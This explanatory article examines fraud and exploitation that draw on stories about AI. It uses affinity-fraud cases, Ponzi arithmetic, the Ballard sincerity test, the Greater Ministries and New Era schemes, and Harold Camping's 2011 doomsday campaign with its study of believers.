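# Fraud and exploitation built on AI salvation and doom narratives

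## How fraud through shared belief works and where the law draws the line

Some sellers and fundraisers take money by telling stories about what artificial intelligence (AI) will do to people. In a salvation narrative, AI will bring wealth, rescue or endless life to those who join in time. In a doom narrative, AI will soon destroy humanity, the economy or the listener's livelihood. Salvation narratives have helped sell investments, cryptocurrency and digital copies of the dead, and doom narratives have helped raise donations and sell products. Some of the people who made these appeals were thieves, but others broke no law, and many believed everything they said.

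Many well-informed people sincerely believe the salvation story or the doom story, and some believe both. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One of the signatories, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, argued in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that AI might compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten, and perhaps double the human lifespan.

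Somebody who wants to raise money on fear of AI no longer has to find a small sect of believers first, because many Americans already worry about it. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll from May 2023, 61% of Americans said that AI could threaten civilization, though that figure doesn't measure how many would pay anyone because of that fear.

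### Why fraud spreads among people who trust one another

In affinity fraud, a real or pretended member of a group uses the members' trust in one another to spread a fraud among them. In its investor guide *Affinity Fraud*, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US investment regulator, lists congregations, immigrant communities, workforces and the military among the targets. The SEC's *Affinity Fraud Cases* (2023) includes cases involving Haitian Americans, Hmong Americans, Navy veterans and police officers.

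The pitch does not have to mention the group's beliefs. On August 13, 2026, the SEC sued three men from Toms River, New Jersey, over a scheme that raised about $47 million, mainly in Orthodox Jewish communities. According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2026), Leor Moshe, an active member of the community, told at least 87 investors that his company would use their money to make short-term loans to small businesses. He promised fixed returns of 22% to 53% on one-year investments. He allegedly made few loans, if any, and spent at least $11 million on himself, some of it on gambling debts. Investors lost more than $25 million, according to the complaint.

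Moshe pleaded guilty to wire fraud the same day and is due to be sentenced on December 16, according to *Toms River man admits $47 million fraud targeting Orthodox Jewish community* (Wildstein, 2026). Two salesmen, Jacob Goldman and Isaac Odes, face only civil charges, for acting as unregistered brokers and not for fraud (SEC, 2026). The finer details of the scheme remain SEC allegations.

The scheme began with people vouching for Moshe. Most of the investors had little financial experience and trusted him because they shared his social world. Two of the investors the SEC describes never spoke to him and knew only the man who had recommended him. At least 13 investors received a *heter iska*, a contract that recasts an interest-bearing loan, which Jewish law forbids, as a partnership with shared profits. For some, it was the only formal paperwork they got, and though it addressed the religious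 ban on interest, it didn't establish whether the investment was sound.

Trust of this kind makes checking awkward, because asking a fellow member for audited accounts hints that he may be a thief. The SEC's *Investor Alert* on common ties notes that people find it hard to believe a man from their own church would cheat them, and that they are usually right. The fraud works because trust inside a group normally saves everyone the effort of checking. When one investor did ask Moshe for a list of borrowers, Moshe said the information was confidential. Direct evidence that loyalty suppresses checking is thin. The survey of 1,030 people in *Mechanisms of affinity fraud victimization* (2024) found that religiosity and, to a lesser extent, trust were associated with choosing to invest through someone from one's own group, but this correlation doesn't show why.

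There is much better evidence on how payouts turn members into recruiters. It comes from WinCapita, a Finnish investment club that ran from 2003 to 2008, took in more than €100 million and never made a real trade. Nobody could join without a personal invitation, so police interviews allowed Rantala (2016), in *How Do Investment Ideas Spread through Social Interaction?*, to trace who had recruited whom. Members could withdraw money after six months. The median gap between an inviter's joining and the invitee's was seven months, and most newcomers joined after their inviter had already made a profit. A recruiter of that sort is a sincere witness: he has been paid, and he says so. (He also had a reason to say so, since the club credited sponsors with €200 per recruit and a fifth of the recruit's paper profits.)

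Most WinCapita members recruited at most two people, while a few recruited a great many. This imbalance made the scheme spread much faster. In Rantala's simulation, news starting from the founder reached every investor in 15 steps through the real network, compared with an average of 161 steps through a random network with the same number of recruiters and the same average number of recruits. One well-connected enthusiast may therefore be worth more to a fraudster than dozens of ordinary believers.

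Moshe's salesmen relied on the same kind of proof. Odes texted a prospect that payments to investors "never dragged", and Goldman forwarded a voice note from a satisfied customer. Goldman also tried to recruit an investor as a salesman, telling him to offer people 25% a year and keep 10% for himself.

*Who Gets Swindled in Ponzi Schemes?* (Deason, Rajgopal and colleagues, 2015) covers 376 schemes that the SEC prosecuted between 1988 and 2012. About 10% of them involved religious ties and 11% involved family or friends. Schemes with such ties lasted longer but did not raise significantly more money. Schemes that paid commissions or referral rewards raised roughly 60% more than those that did not, other things equal, though the statistical model explains very little of the variation between schemes. The sample also leaves out schemes that the SEC never caught. With those limits, the results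 suggest that shared ties mostly help a fraud last longer and that commissions help it raise more money.

Part of that time passes because victims stay silent. The usual explanation is that they are ashamed and do not want to embarrass themselves or their group, particularly if a leader they admire took part. An older US government page, also titled *Affinity Fraud*, adds that victims often try to work things out inside the group and never go to the authorities. Surveys of fraud victims in general suggest that shame is a smaller factor. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) found that only 13% of scams were reported to the Federal Trade Commission or federal police. Where the victim had told nobody, 75% of respondents said the victim had seen no hope of getting the money back, and 58% cited uncertainty about where to report. In CFP Board's *Don't Fall for It* (2026), a survey by the body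 that certifies US financial planners, a quarter of the victims who had not gone to the police blamed embarrassment or shame. Most of the scams in Gallup's survey were things like fake websites and phone calls, so shame may well matter more when the thief belongs to the victim's congregation, though nobody seems to have measured this.

The WinCapita case suggests that action can also be delayed simply because a scheme that is still paying out has no victims to complain. When a television journalist questioned the club in September 2007, the authorities took no visible action. Many members concluded that the authorities must have looked into it and found nothing wrong, which strengthened their faith. Some refused to accept that it had been a fraud even after the founder had fled the country.

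### The arithmetic of a Ponzi scheme

In a Ponzi scheme, the promoter pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls it profit. Suppose he takes in $1 million, promises 10% a month and earns nothing. He owes $100,000 each month and can pay it only from the $1 million, so the account is empty after ten payments. By then every investor has received exactly what he put in, but thinks of it as profit and believes his original stake is still invested.

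If the promoter pays out a fraction *r* of the deposits each month and keeps a share *c* for himself, the money lasts (1 − *c*)/*r* months. The average promoter in Deason and colleagues' sample kept about 29%, which would cut the ten months to seven.

New deposits postpone the collapse, but the promoter has promised the same return on each of them. To keep his balance at $1 million, he has to match every payout with new money, which means raising $100,000 in the first month, $110,000 in the second, and 10% more every month after that. Investors believe they own $3.1 million after one year, nearly $10 million after two, and about $304 million after five, while the account still holds $1 million.

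A scheme that promises smaller returns lasts longer. In September 2025 the SEC (2025) announced charges against Arsalan Rawjani, a leader in the Ismaili Muslim community of North Texas, over a guaranteed dividend of typically 3% to 5% a month. At those rates, $1 million that earned nothing would cover its own dividends for 20 to 33 months. The SEC alleges that Rawjani started in 2021 and stopped paying in late 2023 and early 2024, when his trading did poorly and he could not attract new investors. The money lasts longer when investors leave their "profits" in their accounts, because the promoter doesn't have to pay them out that month, and runs out sooner when many investors withdraw at once.

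Bank records can show the mechanism. On February 10, 2023, Moshe's company received $2 million from one investor, and over the next three days it paid $820,938 to five others. According to the SEC, the account would have held only about $349,000 without the new deposit.

In a pyramid scheme, which is closely related to a Ponzi scheme, payouts depend mainly on recruiting new paying members. Members know that they have to recruit, whereas a Ponzi promoter can tell investors to do nothing. Promoters often combine the two.

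### What a court may ask about a belief

A bank statement is enough to expose a lie about loans like Moshe's, but a claim about God is harder to try in court. The leading American case is *United States v. Ballard*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1944. Guy Ballard, his wife Edna and their son Donald led the "I AM" movement, which taught that immortal "ascended masters" such as Saint Germain had chosen Guy as their messenger. The Ballards sold literature and sought money and members through the mail. They also said they could heal diseases, including incurable ones, and had already healed hundreds of people.

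After Guy's death, federal prosecutors charged Edna, Donald and others with mail fraud. The trial judge told the jurors to decide only whether the defendants had honestly believed the claims, not whether the claims were true. The jury convicted, but an appeals court ordered a new trial, holding that the jury should also have considered whether the claims were true.

The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court by five votes to four. Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the majority that the Constitution bars juries from deciding whether religious doctrine is true: "Men may believe what they cannot prove." He reasoned that if one jury could jail the Ballards because it found their teachings false, a hostile jury elsewhere could jail people who believed in the miracles of the New Testament.

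The four dissenters were also divided. Chief Justice Harlan Stone, joined by two colleagues, thought the majority protected too much. He argued that if a man raises money by saying he has cured hundreds of people, the government should be free to prove that no such cures took place. Justice Robert Jackson wanted more protection than the majority gave and would have dismissed the case altogether. He raised the best objection to the rule, and the majority had no real answer to it. He did not see how jurors could separate what a person believes from what they themselves find believable, since the stranger the doctrine, the more likely they are to conclude that its preacher is lying.

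In 1946 the Court overturned the Ballards' convictions and threw out the indictment because the trial court had kept women off its juries. The 1944 ruling still stands and is the source of the sincerity test, under which a court may ask whether a speaker believed a religious claim but not whether the claim is true. Douglas's opinion settled only that courts may not judge the claim's truth. Later courts relied on his opinion to hold that they may judge the speaker's sincerity.

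A prosecutor can therefore try to prove that a preacher doesn't believe the doctrine he sells, for instance with private messages in which he laughs at it, or that he lied about an ordinary fact. Even Jackson accepted that a religious leader who collects money for a church building and spends it on himself has committed fraud, whatever his religious beliefs. In the case of the cryptocurrency INDXcoin, a court can examine what the founders did with the buyers' money, even though it can't rule on their claim that God spoke to them.

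Most stories about AI are not religious, so *Ballard*'s protection for religious claims does not cover a man who says that his software earns 20% a month. A jury may ask whether the software exists. Forecasts are harder to judge, even when they are secular. Nobody can prove today that AI will not end humanity in 2040, or that no future machine will revive a preserved brain. A court therefore has to ask whether the speaker honestly believed the prediction and whether the present facts he offered in support were true. A preacher faces a similar test under *Ballard*. Some additional rules apply to charitable appeals.

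### Telling fraud from exploitation and honest error

Fraud here means getting money by making a statement one knows is false. (Securities law also covers recklessness, which is why the SEC alleged that Moshe "knew or was reckless in not knowing" that his statements were false.) Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's hope, fear or ignorance, and it may be lawful. A company that charges a frightened retiree several months' pension for a course on surviving AI, and describes the course accurately, has not lied. A sincere appeal that proves wrong may cost the payer just as much as fraud or exploitation, but it involves neither deceit nor unfair dealing, because the speaker believed the reason he gave and dealt openly with the people who paid.

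People also move between categories. A promoter may begin in good faith, lose money, and then lie to hide the loss. A single scheme can have a liar at its centre and honest believers around it, as WinCapita did. A sincere belief about the future of AI is no defence for lying about where the money went.

Four questions help to place a case:

1. What did the seller or fundraiser promise?
2. When could anyone check it?
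3. Where did the money go?
4. How could a payer get out?

Moshe promised fixed returns from business loans. Investors could see their payments arrive, mostly on time until about May 2023, but had no way to check the loans. Their money went into an account he controlled, and a large part of it then went to him. Most investors had to wait a year for their principal, which was backed by guarantees that proved worthless. Anyone who had pressed the third question would have found the fraud years earlier, but the payments that reassured investors were relevant only to the second.

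With AI narratives, the hardest question is when anyone can check whether a promise has been kept. A promised monthly return can be checked after a month, but a promise of revival after death, or of rescue from a catastrophe that has not happened, may never come due in the payer's lifetime. Judging whether such a promise is fraudulent then depends almost entirely on where the money goes and on what terms people can leave.

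The subject is money that people hand over because of a story about AI, which excludes frauds that only use AI as a tool. For example, scammers have used AI to fake pastors' faces and voices and ask their congregations for donations. Those victims are deceived about who is speaking, whatever they think about AI, so the remedies are mostly ways of verifying identity.

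## Greater Ministries International and New Era: gifts that were to be doubled

In the 1990s, two American organizations told Christians that money they gave away would come back doubled. Greater Ministries International, a church in Tampa, Florida, told ordinary churchgoers that God would provide the return. The Foundation for New Era Philanthropy, near Philadelphia, told colleges, charities and rich donors that the return would come from anonymous philanthropists. Both were Ponzi schemes. Courts settled most of the facts long ago, so the two cases are a good baseline for the newer ones.

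### Luke 6:38 and the Liberian gold mine

Gerald Payne, the pastor who founded Greater Ministries, ran the program from about 1993 with his wife Betty. *A Gospel Gold Mine or a Sinking Pyramid?*, a January 1999 investigation in the evangelical magazine Christianity Today, describes how it worked. Supporters sent a "gift" each month, usually in cash. The ministry mailed back packets of new $50 bills until the payments came to twice the gift, which was supposed to take about 17 months. On a gift of $10,000, equal payments would be almost $1,200 a month, so the gift would cover only the first eight payments.

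The preachers cited Luke 6:38, "Give, and it shall be given unto you." They also read the letter of James as predicting an "end time transfer of wealth" from the heathen to the righteous, and told audiences they were part of it. The ministry offered a financial explanation as well, claiming to trade gold and silver abroad and to own mines in Africa. In November 1998 Payne told a crowd that he had rights to a Liberian mine holding $40 billion worth of gold. Liberia was recovering from a long civil war, which made the claim hard to check, and the ministry published no accounts. A court-appointed receiver later found no evidence of legitimate investments, according to Christianity Today's *$100 Million in Losses at Greater Ministries*.

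Merle Calkins, a Pennsylvania pastor who gave to the program and whose household received as much as $1,000 a month, told Christianity Today, "I don't know how it works. I don't want to know." Michael Miller, who part-owned a care home in the same town, heard about the program from Calkins. He sold property, refinanced his home, borrowed heavily, and by his own account put in $98,000. He also held meetings to recruit others.

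### What the word "gift" was for

The ministry's first pledge forms, for programs called "Double Your Money" and "Double Your Blessings", included a printed repayment schedule. Florida's banking department ordered the ministry to stop because it was selling unregistered securities. Payne's ministry then introduced "Faith Promises", with a form that dropped the schedule and had givers declare that the money was a gift. The North American Securities Administrators Association (NASAA), which represents state investment regulators, reported in *State securities cops warn about religious "affinity fraud"* (1999) that church officials told investors securities law did not apply to "gifts". The officials also said that the payments back were "blessings" and therefore tax-free.

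The relabelling worked for a while. American law generally treats an arrangement as a security if people put money into a common enterprise and expect profits from someone else's efforts. In February 1997 a Florida appeals court applied this test to the wording of the new form. Judge Patterson (1997), in *Greater Ministries International, Inc. v. State*, wrote that the wording "shifts any supposed 'expectation of profits' from Greater Ministries to a supreme deity." The court upheld the ban on the two older programs but lifted it for Faith Promises. It added in a footnote that deceptive trade practices law might still apply to how the ministry promoted the program.

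The trial judge was closer to the truth in calling the programs "functionally indistinguishable", because the spoken pitch still promised a doubling. In an article on the federal case against Greater Ministries, the Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which monitors extremist groups, quotes a videotape from October 1997. "We don't promise you nothing," Patrick Talbert, one of the elders, told an audience in Indianapolis. He then said that nobody had lost a dime in nine years "and we double everything."

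Greater Ministries handed out fliers about its court victory, but the ruling also gave federal investigators a reason to hurry, according to law enforcement sources quoted in Christianity Today's *Greater Ministries Leaders Arrested* (1999). Later courts looked beyond the program's form to how it worked. In 1999 state lawyers gave a federal judge videotapes, affidavits and repayment timetables, and he permanently banned Faith Promises. In 2003 a federal court held that the program had been a security and awarded damages of more than $50 million against each of twelve elders, according to Church Law & Tax's *Securities*.

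### Defying the regulators

Many of the people Payne wanted to reach already distrusted officials. His ministry had close ties to the antigovernment "Patriot" movement, whose followers talked of banking conspiracies and a coming world government. It also did well among the Amish and Mennonites of Pennsylvania, who remember centuries of persecution. The leaders could present every official order to these audiences as another attack on Christians.

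Pennsylvania's securities regulator issued a cease-and-desist order in 1995 and renewed it in 1996. California and Ohio issued orders too. In November 1998 a Pennsylvania judge barred the ministry from soliciting in the state, and less than three weeks later it held a meeting there that drew nearly 1,000 people. Payne told them he had been "purging the computers" in the offices so that federal agents could not read the files. The judge ordered refunds, but Payne swore in an affidavit that to comply "I would have to deny my faith in God". On March 1, 1999, the judge fined the ministry $6.4 million. Federal agents arrested Payne and six others eleven days later.

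He did not tolerate doubt among his own followers either. "If I catch you doubting, guess what happens?" he asked one audience. "You come out." June Smith, a retired businesswoman, stated in an affidavit that she put in $261,500 and got $129,265 back before the ministry "prayed out" her membership of the program. She said the ministry put a curse on her family when she protested. At the start of 1999, she and Miller were the only participants who had made formal statements about their losses.

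Greater Ministries kept a large part of its money in a single Colorado bank. When the bank failed in July 1998, the ministry lost about $20 million in uninsured deposits, and by September its payments had almost stopped. If it had really had $40 billion in gold, it could easily have covered the loss. In December the directors wrote to givers that monthly payments were over because "God is not locked into a set pattern," Christianity Today reported in *$12 Million Fraud Scheme Parallels Greater Ministries* (1999).

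Christianity Today's *Jury Convicts Greater Ministries of Fraud* (2001) cites an agent of the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) who put the total taken in at $448 million, from more than 18,000 investors. NASAA's *Investment frauds using religion on the rise, state regulators warn* (2001) gives state regulators' figures of $578 million and nearly 20,000 investors. Much of the money was paid to earlier givers, so the losses were smaller. By March 2001 givers had filed claims for more than $190 million, and the bankruptcy trustee had found only a few million to share among them. Church Law & Tax mentions claims of over $800 million, but that is more than the ministry took in, so it can't all be money that givers lost.

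In March 2001 a jury convicted the Paynes and three other leaders on 72 counts in all. Gerald Payne got 27 years. Talbert and Don Hall, the missions director, got nearly 20 years each, and the financial manager got 19, according to Christianity Today's *Greater Ministries Leaders Get Lengthy Prison Terms* (2001).

### New Era's anonymous benefactors

John Bennett, a former manager of drug-treatment programs who had become an adviser to charities, started New Era's matching scheme in 1989 to cover overdrafts. He had been writing checks between his own accounts to create false balances. Judge Scirica recounts in *United States of America v. John G. Bennett, Jr.* (1998) that Bennett asked friends for charitable donations and told them a wealthy donor would match the money after a few months.

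Later Bennett made the offer directly to charities, colleges and museums. They were to deposit money with New Era, usually for six months, and receive double. Bennett told them that very rich philanthropists wanted to give anonymously and required a match so that charities would raise funds on their own. These benefactors did not exist, but the story was plausible because donors do give anonymously and matching grants are common. According to Judge Ludwig (1998), in *United States v. Bennett*, 97% of the money in the matching program came from the participants.

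Bennett had good references. The investor John Templeton had made him a director or trustee of several mutual funds, and a training institute that Bennett ran for charities used the Templeton name, though Templeton said he had not known about this. Former Treasury Secretary William Simon recommended Bennett to others and lost $3 million himself. "I was fooled," he said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *New Era Founder Took Comfort-and Cash-From Former Treasury Secretary* (1998). Others relied on endorsements like Simon's. A board member of one ministry recalled in Christianity Today's *Ministry Funds Lost in New Era Bankruptcy* that he had set aside his doubts because Bennett "passed muster with so many people we looked up to". None of these endorsers had met a benefactor, so each additional endorsement added little evidence.

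New Era also made itself look selective. An organization needed a nomination from an existing donor, and later had to fill in long forms and visit the headquarters. Intermediaries who brought in money could direct part of the doubled funds to charities of their choice as a "thank offering", though Bennett denied approving this. The checks kept arriving until the last weeks. One association of Christian colleges deposited $350,000 even though its lawyers and auditors had said they could not confirm that the program was sound.

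Bennett let large depositors telephone the brokerage Prudential Securities, give a code number, and confirm that it had bought a US Treasury bill on their behalf. The purchases were real, but Bennett had told Prudential's staff to disclose only the purchase dates, according to Christianity Today's *New Era's Bennett to Prison* (1997). Callers did not learn that the same bills were security for a loan, eventually about $50 million, that he was using to pay other participants.

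### How a tax return gave New Era away

Albert Meyer taught accounting at Spring Arbor College in Michigan, which had begun sending large sums to New Era. He says that when he raised concerns with the college and other Christian organizations, they told him, "You're biting the hand that feeds us."

New Era filed no tax returns until 1993, the year a whistleblower's letter led Pennsylvania's attorney general's office to question Bennett. In its return for that year, New Era reported $41.3 million in contributions and $33,788 in earnings. Bennett had told depositors that their money was in safe accounts and that the interest paid New Era's costs. Even at 3% a year, $41.3 million held for six months would have earned about $620,000. The return didn't show where the money had gone, but the earnings were clearly too low for it to have stayed in the bank for six months.

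Meyer alerted the Wall Street Journal and the SEC, which made inquiries at Prudential. Prudential demanded the benefactors' names and in May 1995 called in its loan. On May 13 Bennett gathered his staff and told them, "I have betrayed you." New Era filed for bankruptcy two days later.

The IRS, which had much better access, had sent an agent to New Era in October 1994 to look for a suspected Ponzi scheme. Bennett told the agent that there was no matching program and produced minutes he had dictated the day before, for board meetings that had never happened. New Era passed the audit, and Bennett showed the IRS's letter to donors who had doubts. He also paid about $50,000 to Andrew Cunningham, an outside accountant who had started asking questions, and told him, "I guess this means there won't be any more hard questions." Cunningham later went to prison for 30 months.

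### How clawbacks repaid the losers

More than $350 million had passed through New Era. Its bankruptcy filing listed liabilities of $551 million, but that included matches that participants had been promised and never received. The youth ministry Young Life, for instance, was listed as a creditor for $11 million, though it had deposited $2.5 million of its own money. Ludwig put the actual cash gap at just over $100 million.

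Charities that had profited from the scheme held part of the missing money. Suppose one college deposits $1 million in January and receives $2 million in July, and another deposits $1 million in June and loses it when the scheme collapses. The first college's profit is the second college's deposit. In a clawback, the first college returns the extra $1 million so that it can be repaid to the second, and both end up where they started. The first college has to return the money even though it did nothing wrong, but it may already have spent it. AI-safety groups funded by the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX faced the same problem years later.

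A US bankruptcy court can order such repayments in some circumstances, but charities in the New Era case also cooperated under a plan to share their gains and losses. One association promised to return a $100,000 grant within weeks of the collapse. By Bennett's sentencing in September 1997, the trustee had reduced the loss to about $20 million, partly with what Ludwig called "sizable sums" from participants who had doubled their money.

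Greater Ministries' victims recovered almost nothing by comparison, probably in large part because of who held the winnings. New Era had paid them to known institutions with bank accounts and reputations to protect, while Greater Ministries had mailed banknotes to thousands of households and erased records.

### Sincere belief as a defence

Bennett's lawyers wanted to argue that "religious fervor", not criminal intent, had driven him. Judge Ludwig barred psychiatrists from telling the jury whether Bennett could have formed an intent to defraud, because the rules of evidence leave that question to jurors. But he was willing to admit evidence that Bennett's condition had made him believe his particular statements were true. The first part of *New Era's Bennett to Prison* overstates this ruling by reporting that the judge did not allow the lawyers' argument. Bennett offered no further evidence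 and in March 1997 pleaded no contest to 82 counts, accepting conviction without admitting guilt.

It is hard to see what he could have offered. The sincerity test would have required a jury to respect his belief in a divine mission, but that belief had no bearing on whether nine benefactors had signed trust agreements.

At sentencing, Ludwig accepted that Bennett had, "on one level", seen the work as in keeping with his faith, and found that his thinking had been seriously distorted. This was one of three reasons Ludwig gave him 12 years when the guidelines called for at least 19 and a half. The others were Bennett's earlier charitable work and his help in recovering the money. Ludwig considered each reason enough by itself to justify the shorter sentence, so it's impossible to say whether Bennett's sincerity made a difference. An appeals court upheld the sentence in 1998.

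Greater Ministries' lawyers argued that no court could reject their clients' reading of Luke 6:38. Some givers testified that they had expected only God's blessing, but many others said under oath that the ministry had promised to double their money. The jurors had to decide only what the leaders had promised and where the $50 bills came from, not whether God rewards generosity. When Gerald and Betty Payne told the sentencing judge that the Holy Spirit had guided them and they had broken no law, he added 16 months to the sentence he had planned for Betty.

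### Distrust of outsiders and trust in insiders

Payne taught his followers to discount warnings from outside, so an order from a regulator could strengthen their loyalty. Bennett sought as much outside approval as he could get, from financiers, a brokerage and the IRS. To look like a respectable charity, he eventually had to file public documents, which exposed his scheme to outside scrutiny. Payne filed no such documents, and it took court orders, a bank failure and a police raid to open his books.

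Both schemes also discouraged questions and rewarded recruiters. New Era warned organizations that it would exclude them for asking questions its literature did not cover, much as Payne threw out doubters at Greater Ministries. Greater Ministries secretly paid recruiters a 5% commission, which insiders called "gas money". Prosecutors alleged that one director had collected more than $400,000 of it.

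### How common such frauds are

After Payne's sentencing, NASAA announced that regulators in 27 states had acted over three years against hundreds of people and companies that used religion to win investors' trust. By its count, the cases involved more than 90,000 investors. A 1989 survey by NASAA and the Council of Better Business Bureaus had found 15,000 investors and losses of over $450 million in the previous five years.

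NASAA concluded that religious fraud was rising dramatically, but it counted known cases rather than a sample, and that count would also rise if regulators looked harder. A few very large schemes account for most of the money. NASAA attributed nearly $1.5 billion in losses to just three schemes. That is close to the total the three had taken in, so it probably includes money they had already paid back to investors. Deason and colleagues' figure of about one SEC case in ten is a better guide to how common religious ties are.

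The Baptist Foundation of Arizona, one of NASAA's three giants, began by managing church building funds and retirement savings, and invested much of the money in local property. It had no invented benefactor or gold mine, but when property prices fell in the late 1980s, its officials hid the losses and, according to regulators, paid existing investors with money from new ones. It raised more than $590 million from over 13,000 people before regulators closed it in 1999.

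## Family Radio and Jim Bakker: raising money on the end of the world

Harold Camping, the president of a Christian radio network in Oakland, California, told his donors that God would judge the world on May 21, 2011, and they paid to help him spread the warning. He promised them no money, unlike Gerald Payne and John Bennett, who promised to double people's money and so had to keep paying it out. Some of Camping's donors gave up their savings, but nobody has shown that he lied to them. Jim Bakker, a television preacher who had gone to prison for overselling hotel stays, later raised money on the end of the world by selling supplies for it.

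### How Camping calculated the date

Camping had co-founded the Family Radio network, which had 164 stations and relays in the United States by 2011. He answered listeners' questions about the Bible on a weekday program that had run for nearly fifty years. In 2005 he published his proofs of the date in his book *Time Has an End*.

*The Economics of Faith* (Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues, 2012) summarizes the calculation. Camping dated Noah's flood to 4990 BC. In Genesis 7:4 God tells Noah that the rain will start in seven days, and 2 Peter compares a day to a thousand years. Camping therefore added 7,000 years to 4990 BC, which gives 2011 because there was no year zero. To find the exact day, he counted 722,500 days from April 1, AD 33, when he believed Jesus had died. The number appealed to him because it is the square of 5 × 10 × 17, and he thought those three numbers stood for atonement,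 completeness and heaven.

On May 21 the saved would rise to heaven, an event many evangelicals call the Rapture. Everyone else would suffer five months of chaos until October 21, when God would destroy all creation.

Camping's arithmetic is correct, but the result depends entirely on which dates and verses he chose. He also had to explain away Matthew 24:36, where Jesus teaches that no man knows the day. He had been wrong once before, when he proposed September 1994 in a 1992 book, though without claiming to be certain. Tom Evans of Family Radio told Good Morning America that some verses in Matthew had thrown Camping "off a correct calculation". This time Camping said there was "no longer any question" about the date.

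### What the campaign cost

Family Radio put up about 2,000 billboards in more than 40 countries and sent caravans of motor homes across North America. Estimates of the cost vary widely. The Christian Post's *Millions Spent Advertising Harold Camping 2011 Judgment Day Predictions* cites tax filings that list more than $5 million for billboards in 2011, plus about $1.6 million for advertising over the three years from 2009. Augenblick and colleagues put the spending in the tens of millions, and an employee told The Gospel Herald he or she estimated it at $100 million.

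The employee's figure is close to the total decline in the network's net assets, which fell from $135 million in 2007 to $29.2 million at the end of 2011, according to Religion News Service (2013). But Family Radio was losing money heavily before most of the billboards went up. In 2009 it reported spending $36.7 million, only $137,000 of it on advertising, and collecting $18.4 million in contributions. The network also discussed the prediction on air every day, so some of its ordinary spending helped spread the prediction and can't be cleanly separated from the cost of the campaign.

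Those 2009 figures come from the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Evangelical radio station that predicted end of the world is raking in the cash*, whose headline is misleading. Evans told the paper that donations had risen as the date approached, but by less than the network was spending, which suggests that the prediction lost money. Camping said he had worked for five decades as an unpaid volunteer.

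Some of his followers quit their jobs or gave away college funds and retirement savings, according to WORLD's *Failed apocalypse predictions threaten end for California radio network*. Robert Fitzpatrick, a retired transit worker from New York, spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements in the city's subway and on its buses. He bought the advertisements himself, so Family Radio never received the money and could not have refunded it.

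The employee who spoke to The Gospel Herald said that most of the staff did not believe the prediction. He had tried to dissuade donors who were letting their homes go into foreclosure to support the campaign. Family Radio also asked Minnesota to move a filing deadline from July 15 to November 15, 2011, more than three weeks after the predicted end of the world. International Business Times' *Family Radio financials under focus following epic failure of Doomsday prediction* called this strange. The request is less strange if staff who did not believe the prediction handled the paperwork, and it is weak evidence of what Camping himself believed, which is what would matter under the sincerity test.

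### Five dollars now or $500 later

The evidence about what his followers believed is much better, because Augenblick and colleagues tested their beliefs with real money in the two weeks before the date. On May 8 and 15 the researchers set up a table outside Camping's Bible study in Alameda, near Oakland, and recruited 27 people. They analyzed the answers of 23, after dropping two visitors who were not followers and a mother and daughter, because the mother had broken the rules by discussing the experiment. For comparison they recruited 29 Seventh-day Adventists outside a church in San Francisco. Adventists also expect Christ to return soon but refuse to name a date. Their church grew out of the Millerite movement, which had expected Judgment Day in 1843.

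Participants received a form showing 50 balls marked with amounts from $1 to $500, and circled every amount they would rather have in four weeks, after May 21, than $5 now. The researchers then tossed coins to decide whether the choice would count. If it did, they drew a ball. A participant who had circled the amount drawn got a check for it, dated four weeks ahead, and anyone else got a $5 check immediately.

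Under these rules, people do best by answering honestly, because the draw sets the amount and holding out can't raise it. Suppose a woman is willing to wait for $20 but circles only amounts above $100, hoping to look tough. If a $50 ball comes up, she gets $5 now instead of the $50 she would have preferred.

The typical Adventist was willing to wait for $7, and the average amount was about $20. One Family Radio member was willing to wait for $200. The other 22 refused every amount below $500, and nearly all of them refused $500 too.

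The researchers turned these answers into a minimum strength of belief. Let *p* be the probability that life goes on after May 21, and let *δ* be what a dollar due in four weeks is worth today to somebody who is sure of being around to spend it. A person who finds $5 now and *v* dollars later equally attractive satisfies

5 = *δ* × *p* × *v*.

For an Adventist with no special fear of May 21, *p* is 1 and *v* is 7, so *δ* is 5/7, or about 0.71. If Family Radio members were equally patient but needed at least $500, then *p* was at most 5/(0.71 × 500), or 1.4%, which means they were at least 98.6% sure that Camping was right.

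Participants might have misunderstood the offer or doubted that the checks would clear. The Adventists gave ordinary answers, which makes both explanations less likely, although Camping's followers may have been warier of academics than the Adventists were. Participants were also unlikely to be showing off to fellow believers, since everyone chose in private.

The researchers also varied how much money it cost to hold the belief. For some participants the choice counted if one coin landed heads, and for others only if four coins all did, a chance of about 6%. When the choice counted, somebody willing to accept any amount above $5 could expect $79 on average. A believer who insisted on the $5 therefore gave up about $37 on average in the first group and less than $5 in the second. The difference had no visible effect on the answers, but with only 23 people, nearly all of them at the upper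 limit, the experiment could hardly have detected one.

Augenblick and colleagues explain the certainty with a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet because the possible reward is so large. In their model, only complete faith earns salvation, but partial belief still distorts a person's decisions, so people either keep their original doubts or become certain. The extreme answers fit this model, but they also fit a simpler account in which people trusted Camping and he told them there was no doubt.

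The sample came from people who attended Camping's classes, so it can't show how many of his radio listeners believed him. About half of those who read the consent form declined to take part. Some members refused because the experiment looked like gambling or Sunday work, and the researchers suspect these were the stricter believers. Ethics rules also kept the researchers from offering life-changing sums.

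Even so, a deadline makes saving look pointless. To somebody who is 98.6% sure that money will be worthless next month, a $100,000 retirement account is worth at most $1,400, so he thinks he loses almost nothing by giving it away. (Some people who expect AI to end the world have stopped saving for retirement for similar reasons.) But the experiment measured only how little believers valued future money, and they kept the $5 they chose. They could have spent their savings on a last holiday instead of donating them. Family Radio also needed to give them a reason to donate, which was that each billboard might warn somebody in time.

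### After the date passed

Augenblick and colleagues also collected all 1,538 messages that believers posted on an online forum in the month before and the month after May 21. Camping had said the Rapture would begin at sunset in New Zealand's time zone and follow the sunset around the world. Two hours after it failed to begin, the forum's moderator posted a 6,600-word essay suggesting midnight in Jerusalem instead. Eight other posts endorsed the idea. After midnight passed there, somebody noticed that the theory didn't account for daylight saving time, which allowed another hour.

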